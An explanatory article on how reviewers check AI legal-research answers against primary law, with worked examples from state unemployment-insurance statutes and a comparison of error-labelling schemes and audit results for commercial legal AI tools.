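# Checking AI-generated legal answers against statutes and regulations: methods, cost and disagreement between reviewers

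## What does it mean to check a legal answer against primary sources?

Lawyers, officials and members of the public now ask AI tools legal questions, and many of these tools cite the law behind their answers. Checking such an answer against primary sources means reading the statutes, regulations and court decisions it cites, deciding whether they support the answer, and looking for relevant law it leaves out. This takes longer than it sounds because the cited page is rarely enough to establish what a legal text means.

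### Statutes, regulations and cases

A primary source is the law itself. The University of Illinois' *Law 627*, a library course in legal research, lists four kinds in the United States. Constitutions establish governments and rank above all other law. Legislatures pass statutes, and administrative agencies make regulations. Courts make case law, and the published decisions of appellate courts bind the lower courts of the same jurisdiction. Texts that comment on the law, such as articles and publishers' summaries, are secondary sources. No court has to follow them, however well they explain the law. Whether a primary source is binding depends on the jurisdiction. An Illinois statute is binding in Illinois, but a court in another state may find it persuasive or ignore it.

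Statutes and regulations often have to be read together. William & Mary Law School's *Regulations Research* explains that an agency can make regulations only where a statute authorises it to, and only within that statute's limits. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, and issues a final rule, which is binding law. A federal statute, 15 U.S.C. § 1453, covers the labelling of consumer goods in general, but the rule on what a fruit juice label must carry is in a regulation, 21 CFR § 101.30 (title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, part 101, section 30), so someone who read only the statute would miss it.

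### How a legal code is organised

Legislatures pass laws one at a time, and a code rearranges them by subject. The United States Code has 54 titles, according to the *Detailed Guide to the United States Code Content and Features* from the Office of the Law Revision Counsel, the House of Representatives office that edits the Code. Titles contain chapters and other units, which contain sections, the basic unit that lawyers cite. Sections divide into subsections, paragraphs, subparagraphs and clauses. The Code omits agency regulations, state law and most temporary acts, so even a perfect search of it covers only part of the law.

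A provision deep in this hierarchy may make no sense alone. In *What Is the Law?*, Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025) give the example of 22 U.S.C. § 9682(a)(1)(C), a sentence fragment about savings and costs from the transfer of agencies and staff "to the Corporation". A reader has to go back to the opening words of paragraph (1) to learn that the fragment describes part of a report to Congress. Those words require the President, within 120 days after October 5, 2018, to send certain congressional committees a reorganisation plan on the listed matters. Separate definitions identify the committees and the corporation (the U.S. International Development Finance Corporation).

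Definitions are also easy to miss because the Code's editors add notes pointing to only some of them. They don't add a note when the definition is in the same chapter or subchapter as the word, and some definitions more than twenty years old have no note either. The lack of a note is therefore not evidence that a word has its everyday meaning.

Effective dates need the same care. A federal act takes effect on the day of its enactment unless the law provides otherwise, and the editors nearly always record any other date in a note under the section, according to the Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *Frequently Asked Questions and Glossary*. Other notes list amendments that will take effect later. A provision that the editors print as a "statutory note" has the same legal force as a numbered section, and a provision that they drop from the Code while reorganising it also remains law.

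Expired rules can also stay in a code next to the rules that replaced them. Unemployment insurance, the field of several examples below, shows how this can mislead readers. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance* page, this joint state and federal programme pays cash benefits to eligible workers, usually those who have lost a job through no fault of their own. Each state runs its own programme and sets its own eligibility rules within guidelines set by federal law.

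*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) works through section 1423 of Vermont's statutes, which covers extended benefits, the further payments made during periods of high unemployment to workers who have used up their regular benefits. Suppose the question is whether Vermont uses a test under which a worker's total wages must reach one and a half times the wages of the best quarter. Subsection (a)(3) contains that test, but it applies only to benefit years that began on or after January 3, 1988 and before March 7, 1993. For later years, subsection (a)(4) instead requires total wages to exceed 40 times the weekly benefit amount. The right answer is no, though a search for the test's wording would suggest yes. The section also uses the term "exhaustee", which is defined in section 1421.

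### What a citation claims

*Bluebook Signals Explained* (Miller, 2026), a Georgetown Law handout on the standard citation manual, describes the convention American lawyers follow about how closely a source must match the sentence before it. A citation with no introductory word means that the source directly supports the statement. "See" means that the support is clear but indirect, so the reader must make a small inference. For example, *Estelle v. Gamble*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision, directly supports the statement that prison officers may not be deliberately indifferent to a prisoner's serious medical needs. A writer who cites it for the statement that proper medical care for prisoners is important needs "see", because the Court did not say so outright. Almost every citation must also give the exact page.

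A lawyer who gives a bare citation to a case makes the fairly precise claim that the case directly supports the statement, and a reader can check this by turning to the cited page. A bare citation in an AI answer looks the same, so a lawyer will naturally assume that the cited source directly supports the answer. Whether that assumption is justified depends partly on how the tool produced the citation.

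### Why a working link proves little

Many AI legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes its two steps. In retrieval, the software searches a database for documents that seem relevant to the user's question, by keywords or by a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. In generation, a language model uses the question and those documents to write an answer, whereas a chatbot without retrieval has only what it learned in training. RAG makes it easier to link an answer to real documents, but either step can go wrong. Retrieval by similarity may find a text that resembles the question but comes from the wrong state or decade, or applies only under a special condition. The model may then misread it, or apply a general rule common in its training data instead of the exception in the text.

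Magesh and colleagues give an example from the early 2024 version of Lexis+ AI, a research tool from the publisher LexisNexis. The tool's answer was wrong because it relied on the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions, which the Supreme Court had established in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* and abandoned in 2022. Every link worked, and the linked case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, was real and no court had overturned it. But the tool had drawn on a passage in *Reynolds* that described *Casey*. When the same tool was asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case by a different judge.

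Newer tools may well make fewer such mistakes, but a link from any tool still shows only that a document exists. A reader needs to know much more than that to check the answer.

### The five parts of a full check

Before relying on an answer, a reviewer (the person who reads the sources and judges the answer) has to establish five things.

1. The source exists, down to the paragraph. Magesh and colleagues caught Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research attributing a statement about deadlines to a paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure. The Rules are real, but they contain no such paragraph.
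2. The source is in force for the dates that matter. The Vermont wage test fails here for a present-day claim. With case law, the reviewer must find out whether a higher court has since overruled the decision or one on which it depends.
3. It applies to this jurisdiction and this question. Afane and colleagues found commercial tools citing employment discrimination statutes in answers about unemployment insurance, apparently because the two share vocabulary.
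4. It supports the claim. Take the question whether Utah waives recovery of an overpaid benefit when the agency caused the mistake. Section 35A-3-603 of the Utah Code does contain a concession for administrative error, but it only stops the department from recovering its attorney fees and costs. Under another subsection the recipient must repay the money regardless of fault.
5. The answer is not incomplete without some other source. In Utah, Oregon and Nevada, the rule that lets people claim benefits while they look only for part-time work is in regulations or agency policy. A reviewer who searched the statutes alone would conclude, wrongly, that these states have no such rule.

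With the first four, the reviewer opens a citation the tool has supplied and compares it with a sentence in the answer. The fifth requires the reviewer to search for an exception, a definition, a regulation or a later decision without knowing whether there is one, and to decide when to stop. A reviewer can therefore confirm every citation in an answer and still pass a wrong conclusion.

### Auditing a tool and relying on an answer

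Two kinds of people do this work, for different purposes. An auditor wants to know how often a tool errs, so they ask it a fixed set of questions, label every answer by the same rules and report a rate. Two groups at Stanford University have done this for commercial legal tools. A sample is often enough. Surani and colleagues, for example, estimated how many of their own system's findings were relevant by reading 50 of them for each research task. Mislabelled answers need not spoil an audit if they are rare and do not all push the rate in the same direction.

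A lawyer with a client must decide whether to act on one particular answer. If a tool is right nine times in ten, the lawyer has reason for some suspicion but still can't tell whether this answer is wrong. An auditor scores a tool against an answer key, which is a set of reference answers, but the lawyer doesn't have one. The lawyer's professional duty to verify applies to the particular answer, so the tool's average accuracy does not satisfy it.

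### Statutory surveys

Much of the best evidence on checking comes from statutory surveys, which compile every provision on one legal question, often across all fifty states. Legal publishers sell them, and legislators and scholars use them to compare laws. The U.S. Department of Labor publishes one every year on unemployment insurance, the *Comparison of State Unemployment Insurance Laws*. According to the department's *State Law Information* page, it covers who is insured, who can claim and how states finance the benefits.

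Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, turned the 2023 edition into a test for AI called LaborBench. They rewrote table column headings as questions, such as whether a claimant in a given state can choose to have state income tax withheld from benefits. They asked each question for every state and took the Department's table entry as the correct answer. They also turned tables that list only the states departing from a federal rule into yes-or-no questions for every state. The field suits such a test because federal law requires all the states to address the same basic issues, while each state drafts its own provisions. It is also far too large to read through. Hariri and Ho's collection of state statutes has 488 million words, and their regulations, from 45 states, add 268 million.

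### Scoring yes-or-no answers

An auditor can check each answer to a yes-or-no survey question against the law and sort it into one of four groups. A true positive is a correct "yes", and a true negative is a correct "no". A false positive is an incorrect "yes", and a false negative is an incorrect "no". The invented example below covers whether a claimant in each of ten states may look only for part-time work.

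| State | Law | Tool's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | True positive |
| B | Yes | Yes | True positive |
| C | Yes | Yes | True positive |
| D | Yes | No | False negative |
| E | No | Yes | False positive |
| F | No | Yes | False positive |
| G | No | No | True negative |
| H | No | No | True negative |
| I | No | No | True negative |
| J | No | No | True negative |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: 7 of 10, or 0.70. Precision is the share of the tool's "yes" answers that are right, here 3 of 5, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the true "yes" states that the tool found, 3 of 4, or 0.75. F1 combines precision and recall into one number by taking their harmonic mean:

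F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. For a tool with a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.10, the ordinary average is 0.55 but F1 is 0.18.

Any one of these numbers can mislead when read alone. A program that answered "no" for all ten states would have an accuracy of 0.60 but miss every state where the correct answer is "yes". One that answered "yes" for all ten would have perfect recall, an accuracy of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.57 without consulting any law. Afane and colleagues scored a baseline that answered "yes" to every question in their comparison. Its precision of 0.50 and recall of 1.00 gave it an F1 of 0.67, higher than that of either commercial tool they tested.

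For statutory surveys, Surani and colleagues care most about recall. A false positive usually comes with a citation, so a reader who opens the source can catch it. When a tool misses a provision (a tool omission), the reader has no citation to open and may never learn that the provision exists. Auditors can count these omissions only by comparing the tool's answers with a key of provisions that somebody else has already found. In a real audit, unlike in an invented table, the key's "Law" column is compiled by people who searched the same codes and may have missed provisions themselves. If a tool answers "yes" where the key has "no", the answer is therefore only an apparent false positive until somebody reads the statute.

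## How is a single answer checked, step by step?

Some states let their unemployment office deduct food stamp debts from a claimant's weekly benefit. These debts, known as overissuances, arise when a household receives more from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps) than it qualifies for. Federal law permits the deduction, but one LaborBench question is whether each state's own statutes authorise it. Afane and colleagues put that question to Westlaw AI, the fifty-state survey tool on the Westlaw platform. It answered yes for Alaska and cited four provisions, all of which exist but none of which authorises the deduction.

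### Splitting the answer into claims

A reviewer starts by writing down the exact question, the date for which the answer must hold, and what would count as a yes. Here, a yes requires a provision that explicitly links SNAP debts to unemployment payments. The reviewer then breaks the answer into separate claims and pairs each with its citation.

| Citation | Statement about the law | Inference in the answer |
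|---|---|---|
| AS 23.20.401 | Alaska deducts child support from unemployment benefits | The state is able to make deductions when a law or agreement allows them |
| AS 23.20.085 | Alaska makes reciprocal arrangements with other states and federal agencies | The state can coordinate SNAP deductions |
| AS 23.20.390 | Alaska recovers improper payments out of later benefits | The state can recover SNAP debts in the same way |
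| 7 AAC 46.021 | SNAP rules allow the state to collect overissuances | This fits the federal policy on deductions |

The statements in the middle column are roughly accurate. The problem is in the right-hand column, which links each statement to SNAP deductions with phrases such as "demonstrates", "supports" and "aligns with", even though the first statute is, by the answer's own description, about child support. A reviewer who checked only that each source exists and matches its description would pass most of this answer, because the conclusion has no citation of its own.

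Many of Westlaw AI's other mistakes follow the same pattern. Asked whether Alaska lets employers make voluntary payments into the unemployment fund to lower their tax rate, it cited general rules on rates and inferred that employers "may take actions, such as voluntary contributions". Its answer for Tennessee included a 120-day deadline and a rule against refunds. According to Afane and colleagues, the section it cited contains neither and doesn't mention voluntary contributions. The section explains how to calculate an employer's reserve ratio, a measure used in setting the tax rate. Reviewers need to list each detail separately because a precise deadline looks like evidence that somebody read the statute.

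### Reading the four Alaska provisions

The first citation, AS 23.20.401, has the heading "Child support interception". In the copy on FindLaw, a free legal website, subsection (b) requires the department to "deduct and withhold" money from unemployment compensation, but only for "child support obligations". Subsection (h) limits that term to obligations under a federally approved child support plan. The section also has its own disclosure duty, payee and rule on administrative costs. If Alaska's legislature needed all these provisions for child support, it probably needed a similar section for food stamps, so the section is evidence against the inference the answer draws from it.

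AS 23.20.085 is easier to misread, because SNAP is a federal programme and the section mentions arrangements with the federal government. According to the full text on FindLaw, those arrangements let a person use unemployment rights earned under one state's law, or under federal law, in a claim elsewhere, and combine wages from several states. The reimbursements in the section pass between the funds that pay the claims, and nothing in it concerns a claimant's debts to another programme.

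The third provision, AS 23.20.390, does allow deductions from future benefits, but according to FindLaw's text, only for debts from money the person wrongly received from the unemployment fund. Subsection (c) extends this to debts owed to other states, again only for benefits under their unemployment laws.

The last source to check is the regulation, 7 AAC 46.021. The Alaska Administrative Code's *Food Stamp Program* lists it under the heading "State options", and Afane and colleagues report that it describes collection within SNAP.

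A provision authorises the deduction only if it allows a SNAP debt to be recovered from unemployment benefits. Two of the Alaska statutes allow deductions from unemployment benefits, but for other debts. The regulation covers SNAP debts but not unemployment benefits. The interstate section covers neither. A reviewer who reads the four provisions quickly and together might think they authorise the deduction, but none of them does, and adding a fifth of the same sort would not help.

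### Alabama and Michigan: one citation each

For Alabama, the same question produced a much shorter answer from STARA, the Statutory Research Assistant built by Surani and colleagues. The answer was yes, with a citation to section 25-11-14. Under subsection (b) of the Code of Alabama's *Uncollected Food Stamp Overissuances* (2023), the secretary "shall deduct and withhold from any unemployment compensation payable" to a person who owes such a debt. Both halves of the authority are in that one sentence, so a reviewer can confirm the yes in a minute or two.

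A careful comparison still finds two differences. STARA's answer said the statute authorises the deduction, but the word "shall" makes it compulsory. The answer also left out subsection (e), under which the section applies only if the state's Department of Human Resources has arranged to reimburse the administrative costs. Neither difference changes the result of a survey of which states have the authority. A lawyer whose client has just lost part of a benefit payment would want to know whether that arrangement exists, which has to be checked outside the statute.

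STARA's answer for Michigan cited only section 421.11 of the Michigan Compiled Laws, and it was wrong. Afane and colleagues found that this section permits the state to share information with the U.S. Department of Agriculture for the food stamp programme. It doesn't give anyone the power to deduct anything. Alabama's statute imposes a duty to notify the benefits agency in subsection (a) and a duty to deduct in subsection (b), and the Michigan section resembles only subsection (a). When checking a provision, it helps to ask who may do what with whose money. Although the answer's brevity didn't make a mistake less likely, this one was quick to find because there was only one provision to check.

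### Checking the date: Vermont

Afane and colleagues concluded from the dates in section 1423 of Vermont's statutes that the state no longer uses the one-and-a-half-times wage test for extended benefits.

By the time they published, in March 2026, Vermont's legislature had rewritten the section, with effect from July 1, 2024. In Vermont Statutes Online's *Eligibility requirements for extended benefits*, the earlier test now appears without any dates, as one of four conditions joined by "and". The later test, that total wages must exceed 40 times the weekly benefit, is another. Suppose a worker earned $14,000 in total, $10,000 of it in the best quarter, and receives $300 a week. The worker passes the later test, since 40 × $300 is $12,000, but fails the earlier one, which requires $15,000. This worker could have met the wage condition under the old wording but can't under the new wording.

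The drafters may have meant only to remove some old dates and revived the test by accident. The change came in the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to technical corrections for the 2024 legislative session* (2024), whose stated purpose was to make "nonsubstantive, technical amendments". The words now in force support a yes, but a reviewer can't tell from the section alone whether the change was intended and would have to find out how the state applies it.

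The answer depends on the date in the question. Hariri and Ho took their answer key from a 2023 compilation, and "no" is correct for that year, but on the face of the statute it is wrong for a claim filed today. The reviewer's copy of the law can also be out of date. FindLaw still showed the old Vermont wording in 2026, so anyone who checked there would have confirmed the outdated answer. The quickest protection is the history note at the foot of a section, which lists each amendment and when it took effect.

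### Checking that the section governs: Utah

Afane and colleagues concluded that Utah does not waive recovery of an overpaid unemployment benefit after an agency error, because section 35A-3-603 waives only the attorney fees and costs. The full section, in the Utah Legislature's *Workforce Services Amendments* (2020), supports their answer. It normally lets the department recover those fees "in addition to the principal sum plus interest", so when they are waived, the department can still recover the principal and interest, although another subsection cancels the interest if the recipient was not at fault.

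Their reading of the section is sound, but the section probably doesn't govern unemployment benefits. It is in chapter 3 of the title, and the deductions it lists are from cash assistance, SNAP and similar aid. They may have chosen it because the chapter's definition of "overpayment" in the Utah Code covers money from any "state or federally funded benefit program". But chapter 4 deals with unemployment benefits and has its own rule, and lawyers ordinarily apply a specific rule ahead of a general one.

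That rule, section 35A-4-406(5) in the Utah Code's *Benefits and Eligibility*, is more lenient. A person who was not at fault "is not liable to repay the sum", though the state will deduct it from any future unemployment benefits. Under the Utah Admin. Code's *Nonfault Overpayments*, a claimant is not at fault for the department's error if the claimant followed instructions and gave complete information. The state may also waive the deduction, but only if the claimant will be unable to afford more than the basic needs of survival for at least several months.

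The answer "no" is probably correct, since Utah does not waive recovery merely because the agency made the error, though one could argue that cancelling the duty to repay is already a partial waiver. But the explanation is wrong. A claimant who relied on it would think they had to repay the money immediately, when under chapter 4 they may never have to pay anything out of pocket. An auditor who compared only the yes or no with an answer key would have missed the faulty explanation.

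### Why omissions need a different check

A reviewer could not have found section 35A-4-406 by reading section 35A-3-603 more closely, because 35A-3-603 does not refer to it. Williams (2026) bases an argument about human review on this problem in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI. An error of commission, such as an invented case, a misquotation or a wrong account of what a court decided, is present in the output, so the reviewer can compare it with the source. An error of omission is a controlling authority or material fact that is missing from the output, and nothing in the output points to it. Williams concludes that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work the tool was supposed to do, so reviewing the output can't satisfy a duty to catch omissions, "even in principle".

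However, a reviewer can sometimes find what an answer left out by reading the cited law. Statutes often use phrases such as "except as provided" and "as defined in", and a reviewer who follows them will find some missing exceptions and definitions. Alabama's cost condition, for example, was in the section that STARA cited. This works only for omissions that the cited text contains or refers to, and only if the reviewer opens the source, not just the answer.

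For the rest, the reviewer has to search. In the Alaska case, that means looking for a food stamp provision that neither Westlaw AI nor anyone else cited. Reading a list of section headings is a quick way to start. Justia, another free legal site, has a 2017 list of Alaska's benefit provisions with headings for child support interception and voluntary tax withholding, but none for food stamps. This is mild evidence that the answer is no, because the list is old and a heading may not mention everything in its section. For example, the Utah Code puts the state's power to deduct SNAP debts in the same subsection as its child support deductions.

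The reviewer also has to search beyond the obvious chapter. The Alabama Code's *Deduction of child support obligations* (2006) is section 25-4-152, but the state's food stamp deduction is seven chapters away, in a chapter called "Directory of New Hires". Terms also vary by state. Utah uses "SNAP benefits", while the Arizona Legislature's *Recovery of uncollected overissuance of food stamp coupons; definitions* and the West Virginia Legislature's *Food stamp overissuance intercept of unemployment benefits* both use "food stamp coupons". A search for "SNAP" alone would miss those two provisions.

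States often copy federal law, so the reviewer can also search for federal references. The Alabama and West Virginia statutes both refer to section 13(c)(3) of the Food Stamp Act of 1977, and searching Alaska's code for that reference might find a provision that uses none of the expected words. If the headings, the word searches and the federal reference all turn up nothing, the reviewer can reasonably stop and record that they found no authority and where they looked. That finding is weaker than a yes, which one sentence of statute can prove.

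### Can a second tool find what the first one missed?

Repeating every search by hand would remove much of the reason for using the tool, so it matters whether a check that takes less work is good enough. Afane and colleagues did not set out to test this, but their results allow a rough test.

One example is the question of which states have an alternative base period, a second way of counting past wages for claimants who don't qualify under the usual one. The answer key lists 38 states. STARA missed Arizona, Nevada and Wisconsin. Westlaw AI found those three and missed only South Dakota, which STARA had found, so together the two tools found all 38.

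Westlaw AI answered yes for 49 states, so a program that always answered yes would have done as well. Still, a reviewer who started from STARA's list and read Westlaw AI's citations only where the two disagreed would have opened the provisions of about fourteen states and recovered all three omissions. That is much less work than searching every state where STARA answered no. The reviewer would not have rechecked Wyoming, where both tools wrongly answered yes. Wyoming's statute lets a state commission define a different base period by regulation, but Afane and colleagues did not count the power to create an alternative as an alternative.

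Results were worse on the question about employers' voluntary contributions. Of the key's 28 states, STARA missed Louisiana, New Mexico, New York and Michigan. Westlaw AI missed Kansas, West Virginia, New York and Michigan. Lexis+ AI found only eight states, all of which the others had also found. A reviewer with all three tools would therefore still have missed New York and Michigan, and would also have read through 16 mistaken answers from Westlaw AI.

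Ecologists who want to know how many animals live in a wood have a method that seems to fit this problem. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of a second catch carry marks. With two searches, the estimated total is:

total ≈ (found by first search × found by second search) ÷ found by both

For the alternative base period, with mistaken answers removed, this gives 35 × 37 ÷ 34, or about 38, which matches the key. For voluntary contributions, it gives 24 × 24 ÷ 22, or about 26, but the key has 28. The method assumes that a provision missed by one search is no more likely than others to be missed by the second. Legal searches often violate this assumption because unusual drafting can cause two tools to miss the same provision. Afane and colleagues attribute many of STARA's misses to keyword filters that excluded provisions with unexpected wording. When both tools miss the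 same provisions, the estimate is too low and the reviewer is more confident than they should be.

Asking the same tool again takes even less work. Afane and colleagues put 24 questions to Lexis+ AI twice, first as part of a full survey and then for three states at a time. Twelve answers changed and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%, which implies that eight changes corrected a mistake and four introduced one. A changed answer is therefore a useful sign that a state needs a proper search. An unchanged answer is much less informative, because Westlaw AI answered yes to all 24 questions both times and seven of those answers were wrong.

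Independent searches can therefore reveal some omissions without full repetition, so Williams overstates the case in writing that redoing the work is the only way to find them. However, these searches cannot show that no omissions remain. For example, the answer key, STARA and Lexis+ AI all give "no" for Alaska, but Afane and colleagues did not systematically recheck provisions that both STARA and the key had marked absent. The agreement is good evidence for that answer but does not prove it.

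Sampling has a similar limit. Williams argues that statistical methods suit the review of a fixed set of documents, where the total is known, but not a single piece of generated writing. A fifty-state survey is closer to the fixed set. An auditor can randomly pick some of the states where the tool answered "no" and research them from scratch. But if the tool answers "no" for 30 states and is wrong about three, a random sample of ten will miss all three about 28% of the time. A larger sample would give a better estimate of the omission rate. A lawyer with one client in one state has nothing to sample and has to search that state's law.

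## Which labels do reviewers use, and how does the choice change the error rate?

After reading the law behind an answer, a reviewer labels the result, and an auditor then decides which labels count as errors. These decisions greatly affect the published error rate. For one tool in the 2024 Stanford audit, the rate could range from about 3% to 58% depending on how errors were defined, even if everyone agreed on what the answers and the law said.

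### Labelling a whole answer

Magesh and colleagues labeled each answer correct, incorrect or a refusal, and gave correct answers a second label for their citations. An answer is correct if it is true and relevant, and incorrect if it contains any false statement. It is a refusal if the tool declined to answer or produced something irrelevant.

A correct answer is grounded if its important statements have citations to law that supports them and applies to the question. It is ungrounded if an important statement has no citation, and misgrounded if a cited source doesn't support the statement or doesn't apply to the question.

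| Truth | Citations | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Incorrect | No label | Hallucinated |
| Refusal | No label | Incomplete |

Suppose a tool answers that the U.S. Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The answer is accurate if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that recognised the right, and incomplete if it has no citation. If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a 1966 decision on police questioning, it counts as hallucinated, even though it states the law correctly.

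Under their written instructions, labellers mark a whole answer incorrect if it contains one false statement, even one that has no bearing on the question. If the question asks for a formal case citation, they mark the answer incorrect when the year is off by one. A wrong year and a summary that states the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided therefore count equally in the error rate.

Under the instructions, reviewers label an answer "partially correct" if it contains nothing false but leaves out something relevant. Magesh and colleagues merged that label into "correct" before calculating their results, so an omission doesn't raise the hallucination rate unless it makes something in the answer false.

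Computer scientists usually use "grounded" differently, to describe an answer that is faithful to whatever documents the tool retrieved. If a tool answers a question about Utah law by faithfully summarizing a Nevada statute, the answer is grounded in this sense but misgrounded by Magesh and colleagues' definition. Anyone comparing two groundedness figures needs to know which definition each is based on.

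### Labelling disagreements with an answer key

Afane and colleagues first compared yes-or-no answers with the Department of Labor's key. They then read the statutes behind the apparent errors of STARA, the Stanford research tool, and sorted them under three labels. "Correct" means that STARA was right and the key had missed a valid provision. "Reasoning error" means that STARA made a mistake such as confusing two related legal concepts or misreading an exception. "System error" covers the tool's other failures.

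The "correct" group is also labelled "omissions", meaning omissions by the Department's lawyers, not the tool, so they count in the tool's favour. Correcting for gaps in the answer key raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%, which cut its error rate by about half without changing any of its answers.

### Labelling each claim

A single label for a long answer hides how much of it is wrong, so some researchers label each claim separately. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GANDR*, describe a system that drafts legal answers and checks each claim against the source it cites. It uses four labels:

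- Supported: the source backs the whole claim.
- Partial: the source backs only some of it.
- Unsupported: the source doesn't back it.
- Miscited: the answer points to the wrong rule.

One of the paper's examples is the claim that "either party" may terminate a joint marketing contract for a material breach. It is labelled partial because the cited clause mentions breach but doesn't specify who may terminate. The paper's own introduction puts the hallucination rate of commercial legal tools at 17% to 43% and cites Magesh and colleagues, who report 17% to 33% for those tools. The 43% figure is probably for GPT-4, the general-purpose model that their audit included for comparison. The source supports only the lower end of the range, so "partial" would be the right label here too.

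The labels "unsupported" and "miscited" are hard to tell apart, because any citation that fails to support a claim could be called the wrong one. Reviewers can reserve "miscited" for claims that some other source supports, but they then have to find that source. Qian and colleagues found that "miscited" was the least reliable of their software's labels.

Claims that something is absent are also hard to label. The system labelled the claim that the marketing contract does not address ownership of intellectual property "unsupported" because the clause cited for it was about revenue sharing. The claim may still be true, but no single clause can show that a contract lacks something. A "no" answer in a statutory survey has the same problem.

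Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, start from how lawyers review answers about contracts. The researchers, from the legal software company Robin AI and Amazon Web Services, asked four lawyers to describe their method. They then designed a system that splits an answer into "Legal Data Points", which are self-contained pieces of information, and gives each one a tag. A point with a factual error is incorrect. A true point that doesn't help to answer the question is irrelevant, and one that does is correct. The system also adds a missing point for anything important that the answer left out. The scores are:

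correctness = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect)

precision = correct ÷ (correct + irrelevant)

recall = correct ÷ (correct + missing)

F1 is again the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

In one worked example, the question is what a contract's payment terms are. The answer makes two correct points, including that customers must pay invoices within 45 days. It also makes one irrelevant point, that an order form may set different terms, and omits that late payment can lead to suspension of the service. Correctness is 2 ÷ 2, or 1.00, while precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67.

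Precision has an unusual meaning in these formulas because false points lower only the correctness score, whereas a false "yes" in a yes-or-no survey lowers precision. An answer with four correct points, four false ones and nothing irrelevant or missing would have a perfect F1 of 1.00. F1 should therefore always be reported with the correctness score.

The scheme's main advantage is its "missing" tag, which records what the tool left out. The tag works well for a contract, because the reviewer has the whole document. For a question about state law, the reviewer would first have to search the state's statutes for anything the answer omitted.

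### Giving points instead of labels

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tests four AI products on 200 questions about U.S. law and scores their answers on three scales. Law firms supplied the questions and reference answers.

| Criterion | Full marks | Zero | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (0–3) | Substantively correct, with only minor omissions | No answer, or substantively incorrect | 50% |
| Authoritativeness (0–3) | Cites the sources in the reference answer | No citations, or none that support the answer | 40% |
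| Appropriateness (0–2) | Clear enough to share at once | Unusable without a significant rewrite | 10% |

Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% overall, compared with 69% for a group of lawyers who worked without generative AI. The four products averaged about 80% on accuracy alone.

An accuracy score of 80% means that answers averaged 2.4 points out of 3, not that one in five was wrong. A tool could get that score if 80% of its answers were perfect and 20% were worthless, or if every conclusion was right but 60% of its answers lost a point for minor errors or omissions. A lawyer would much prefer the second tool, although both would score 80%.

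Because of the weights, an answer that gets the law wrong can still score 50% if it cites the expected sources in clear prose. Short answers also tend to lose points. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations, the lawyers scored 18% and the AI products 80% to 100%. The lawyers had stated the general position and cited one case but hadn't explained the exceptions. Vals AI suggests that brevity lowered the lawyers' scores in general, because they left out elements that the reference answers contained.

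### One answer under every scheme

Westlaw AI's answer about voluntary contributions in Tennessee shows how much these labeling schemes can differ. According to the answer, employers can make such contributions, have 120 days to do so, and can't get a refund. The section it cited is real but supports none of these claims.

The middle column of the table shows the result of applying each scheme to that answer. The right-hand column shows what the result would be if all three claims were true under some other section and only the citation was wrong.

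| Scheme | The actual answer | If only the citation were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer key | False positive | Correct |
| Magesh and colleagues | Incorrect, so hallucinated | Misgrounded, so hallucinated |
| Afane and colleagues | Reasoning error | No label, since the answer matches the key |
| Qian and colleagues | Three unsupported claims | Three miscited claims |
| Enguehard and colleagues | Three incorrect points, correctness 0 | Three correct points, correctness 1 |
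| Vals AI | At most 10% | At most 60% |
| Only invented sources count | No error | No error |

Afane and colleagues' closest label for a deadline that appears nowhere in the cited text is "reasoning error", which understates the error. The 10% from Vals AI would be for clear writing.

The right-hand column matters more for choosing a scheme. A yes-or-no key may be enough for someone counting how many states allow voluntary contributions, because a wrong citation doesn't change the count. But a lawyer who puts the citation in a court filing needs a scheme that penalises citation errors.

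In a larger example, Qian and colleagues scored the same answers to 185 legal questions in two ways. The lenient score required only the right conclusion. The strict score also required at least one citation, and every citation had to match a passage the system had retrieved. Every system received the same instructions on how to cite its sources. A single model that simply answered each question had an error rate of 43% on the lenient score and 62% on the strict one. A pair of AI agents, one researching and one writing, had error rates of 42% and 78%. Its strict error rate was higher mainly because the researcher agent invented labels for its sources and the writer cited them. Some of the strict failures were only badly formatted citations, but the strict score doesn't test whether the cited passage supports the claim, so it may still be too generous.

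### What the 2024 audit found

Magesh and colleagues ran their audit in spring 2024 and published the final version in 2025. AI models have improved greatly since the audit, so its results are now mainly of historical interest, but it is still a useful test of how labels affect error rates.

The study used 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from practice materials for the bar exam, and 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 contained a false premise. One of these asked for a case showing that pedestrians commit theft if they block sunlight from reaching someone's solar panels.

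The team publicly filed the questions before running the test (preregistration), so they could not keep only the ones that the tools got wrong. They reworded a few questions afterwards, but leaving those out made little difference to the hallucination rates.

The last column below is a further calculation from their figures: hallucinated answers as a share of accurate and hallucinated answers together.

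| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
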